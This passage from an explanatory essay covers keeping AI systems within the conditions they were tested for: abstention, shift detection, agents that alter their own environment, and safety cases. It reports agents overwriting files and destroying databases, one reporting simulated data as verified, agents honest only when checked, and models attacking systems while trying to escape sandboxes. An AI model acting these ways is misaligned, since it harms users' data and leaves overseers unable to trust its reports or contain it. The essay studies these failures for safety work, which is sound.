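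- Advice carries over between similar situations. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation s, and π(s) is the mentor's action there, then |μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′) for some constant L. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of distance based on size alone would be the wrong one.
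- Each new situation comes from a distribution that gives no group of situations more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution. This is the cap on reweighting again, with the baseline in place of P, so the guarantee has an uncertainty set of its own. The algorithm can do without the cap, but only if the mentor's policy comes from a more restricted class.

The number of questions can be very large. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps allows questions on about 3% of them if n = 1, 53% if n = 10 and 93% if n = 100. With n = 10, the bound falls to one question per hundred steps only when T reaches 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from existing data could reduce the number of questions.

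Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain. The reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that acting is worthwhile in one fully familiar situation, and that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region. If situations come from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average shortfall from the best choices goes to zero over time.

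This fails if every situation is far from familiar ones. Suppose all T situations lie at distance T from the familiar ones. In one world, acting always has a payoff of 1, and in another it always has a payoff of 1 − LT. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it acts. Acting once loses LT − 1 in the bad world, while never acting forgoes a total payoff of T in the good one. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the best strategy here is to always abstain. A deployment restricted in this way would be safe but useless.

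Even abstaining is only assumed to be safe. A car that stops suddenly in fast traffic is unsafe, and so is an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records.

### Noticing that deployment has left the set

A set contains distributions, so a single input usually cannot show that deployment has left it. The company with the speech recognizer allowed group 2 up to 20% of recordings. One recording from group 2 is no evidence of a breach, and neither are five in a row on a busy afternoon. If the share rises to 30%, a test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 155 recordings to have a 90% chance of detecting the change. If the ceiling is 0.1% and the true share is 0.2%, the test needs about 12,000 recordings. About 24 of the rare cases will have happened by then, which is too late if even one of them can do irreparable harm.

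A single input is enough to show that deployment has left the set when every distribution in the set gives that input probability zero, as with a five-year-old patient when the set allows only adults. Written conditions like those of an ODD are convenient because software can check them case by case. But inputs such as scans are never exactly alike, so a program must decide which new ones count as unfamiliar.

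That decision needs assumptions too. Suppose a developer fits a detector using only ordinary scans. If it accepts any scans that differ from those it was fitted to, it will miss a new disease that produces exactly those scans. If it accepts none, it will flag every patient. The developer must assume something about how unfamiliar scans differ from familiar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* likewise assumes that the agent can compute distances between situations perfectly. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies when a program can learn to detect such inputs.

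Overlap between new and ordinary cases limits how well any detector can perform. Suppose 70% of patients with the new disease have scans that look just like those of ordinary patients, and the other 30% have scans of a kind never seen before. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary patients can catch at most 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%, of the patients with the disease.

Even a detector that found every unfamiliar input might miss an agent pursuing the wrong goal, because a situation where two goals call for different behaviour may look ordinary. In CoinRun, a new background changes most of the image but calls for the same behaviour whether the agent seeks the coin or runs right. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels, but the two goals can then call for different behaviour. Similarly, an agent that is honest only when checked could be dishonest about an everyday invoice that nobody checks.

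Such an agent would also have little reason to ask for help. The uncertainty-based methods detect when an agent is unsure what to do, but an agent that competently pursues a proxy goal can be quite sure.

### Agents that change their own conditions

An agent with access to a computer can also change its own conditions, for instance by installing software or starting other agents. If each step has a 0.5% chance of taking it outside the set, the agent has about a 63% chance of leaving the set at some point in a 200-step task.

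*Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should abstain more often, points out that many of their actions, such as deleting a record or sending a message, are hard to undo. An early irreversible action limits later corrections, and an unchecked assumption at the second step can affect every step after it. Stopping at the boundary of the set therefore helps only if the agent notices the problem before it takes an irreversible action.

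Recent evidence on this is discouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by language-model agents. In 68 of them, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. Of these 68 runs, the agents acted on the evidence in only 7. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. One noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

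*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and that 75% of those actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Agents recovered from a first mistake about as often whether or not they noticed it. The recovery rate was 76% either way in software engineering, and in general computer use it was 18% when they noticed and 16% when they did not.

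Developers could draw the boundary around actions instead of situations, for example by requiring a person's approval before any deletion. They would then need a way to recognize the restricted actions, but not a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In the same study, a scan for fixed text patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

### Stating the set in a safety case

A restriction is easier to check if developers write down what it assumes. A natural place to do this is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context has to be specific because "deployment" can mean different things. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the word both for releasing a system to certain users and for applying it to certain real-world tasks.

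*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on November 18, says the company has begun to use safety cases. The post describes three stages: research in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments; use by employees; and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance. Given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

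Each stage permits a wider range of conditions, so a review is a good time to check whether the evidence covers the additional ones. The table sketches how a case could state the set for two invented products.

| Part of the case | Chest-scan model | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | Adults, one make of scanner | Listed suppliers, payments under $5,000 |
| Limits on frequencies | Over-70s at most half of patients | Hard to state, since the agent's actions affect later requests |
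| Evidence that use stays inside | Records from earlier hospitals | Earlier use, under supervision |
| Behaviour inside the set | Error rate in each age group | Tests on invented accounts, which the agent may recognize |
| Source of right answers | Laboratory tests | Auditors, who may miss a well-hidden fraud |
| Signs of leaving | A new scanner; monthly counts of ages; a rising error rate | A new payee or an unusual amount |
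| Response | Radiologists take over | The bank holds the payment |

The column for the chest-scan model is fairly easy to fill in with evidence, and the company could support its limits with calibration on past hospitals. In the payments column, the software can enforce the list of suppliers and the ceiling on payments, so part of the boundary is firm. The entries about the agent's goal are the weak ones. A case could address them more openly by listing the proxy goals its developers considered. For each proxy, it would describe a situation inside the set where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and report what the system did. A reviewer could then see which of the listed proxies the developers had not tested, but not the proxies nobody had thought of.

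The University of York advises restricting the conditions further when the evidence falls short, and this would also apply to such an agent. The company might then have to limit the agent to paying suppliers it has paid many times before, in amounts that a person could recover. A general-purpose assistant has far more conditions to exclude, and each exclusion removes something its customers wanted it to do.
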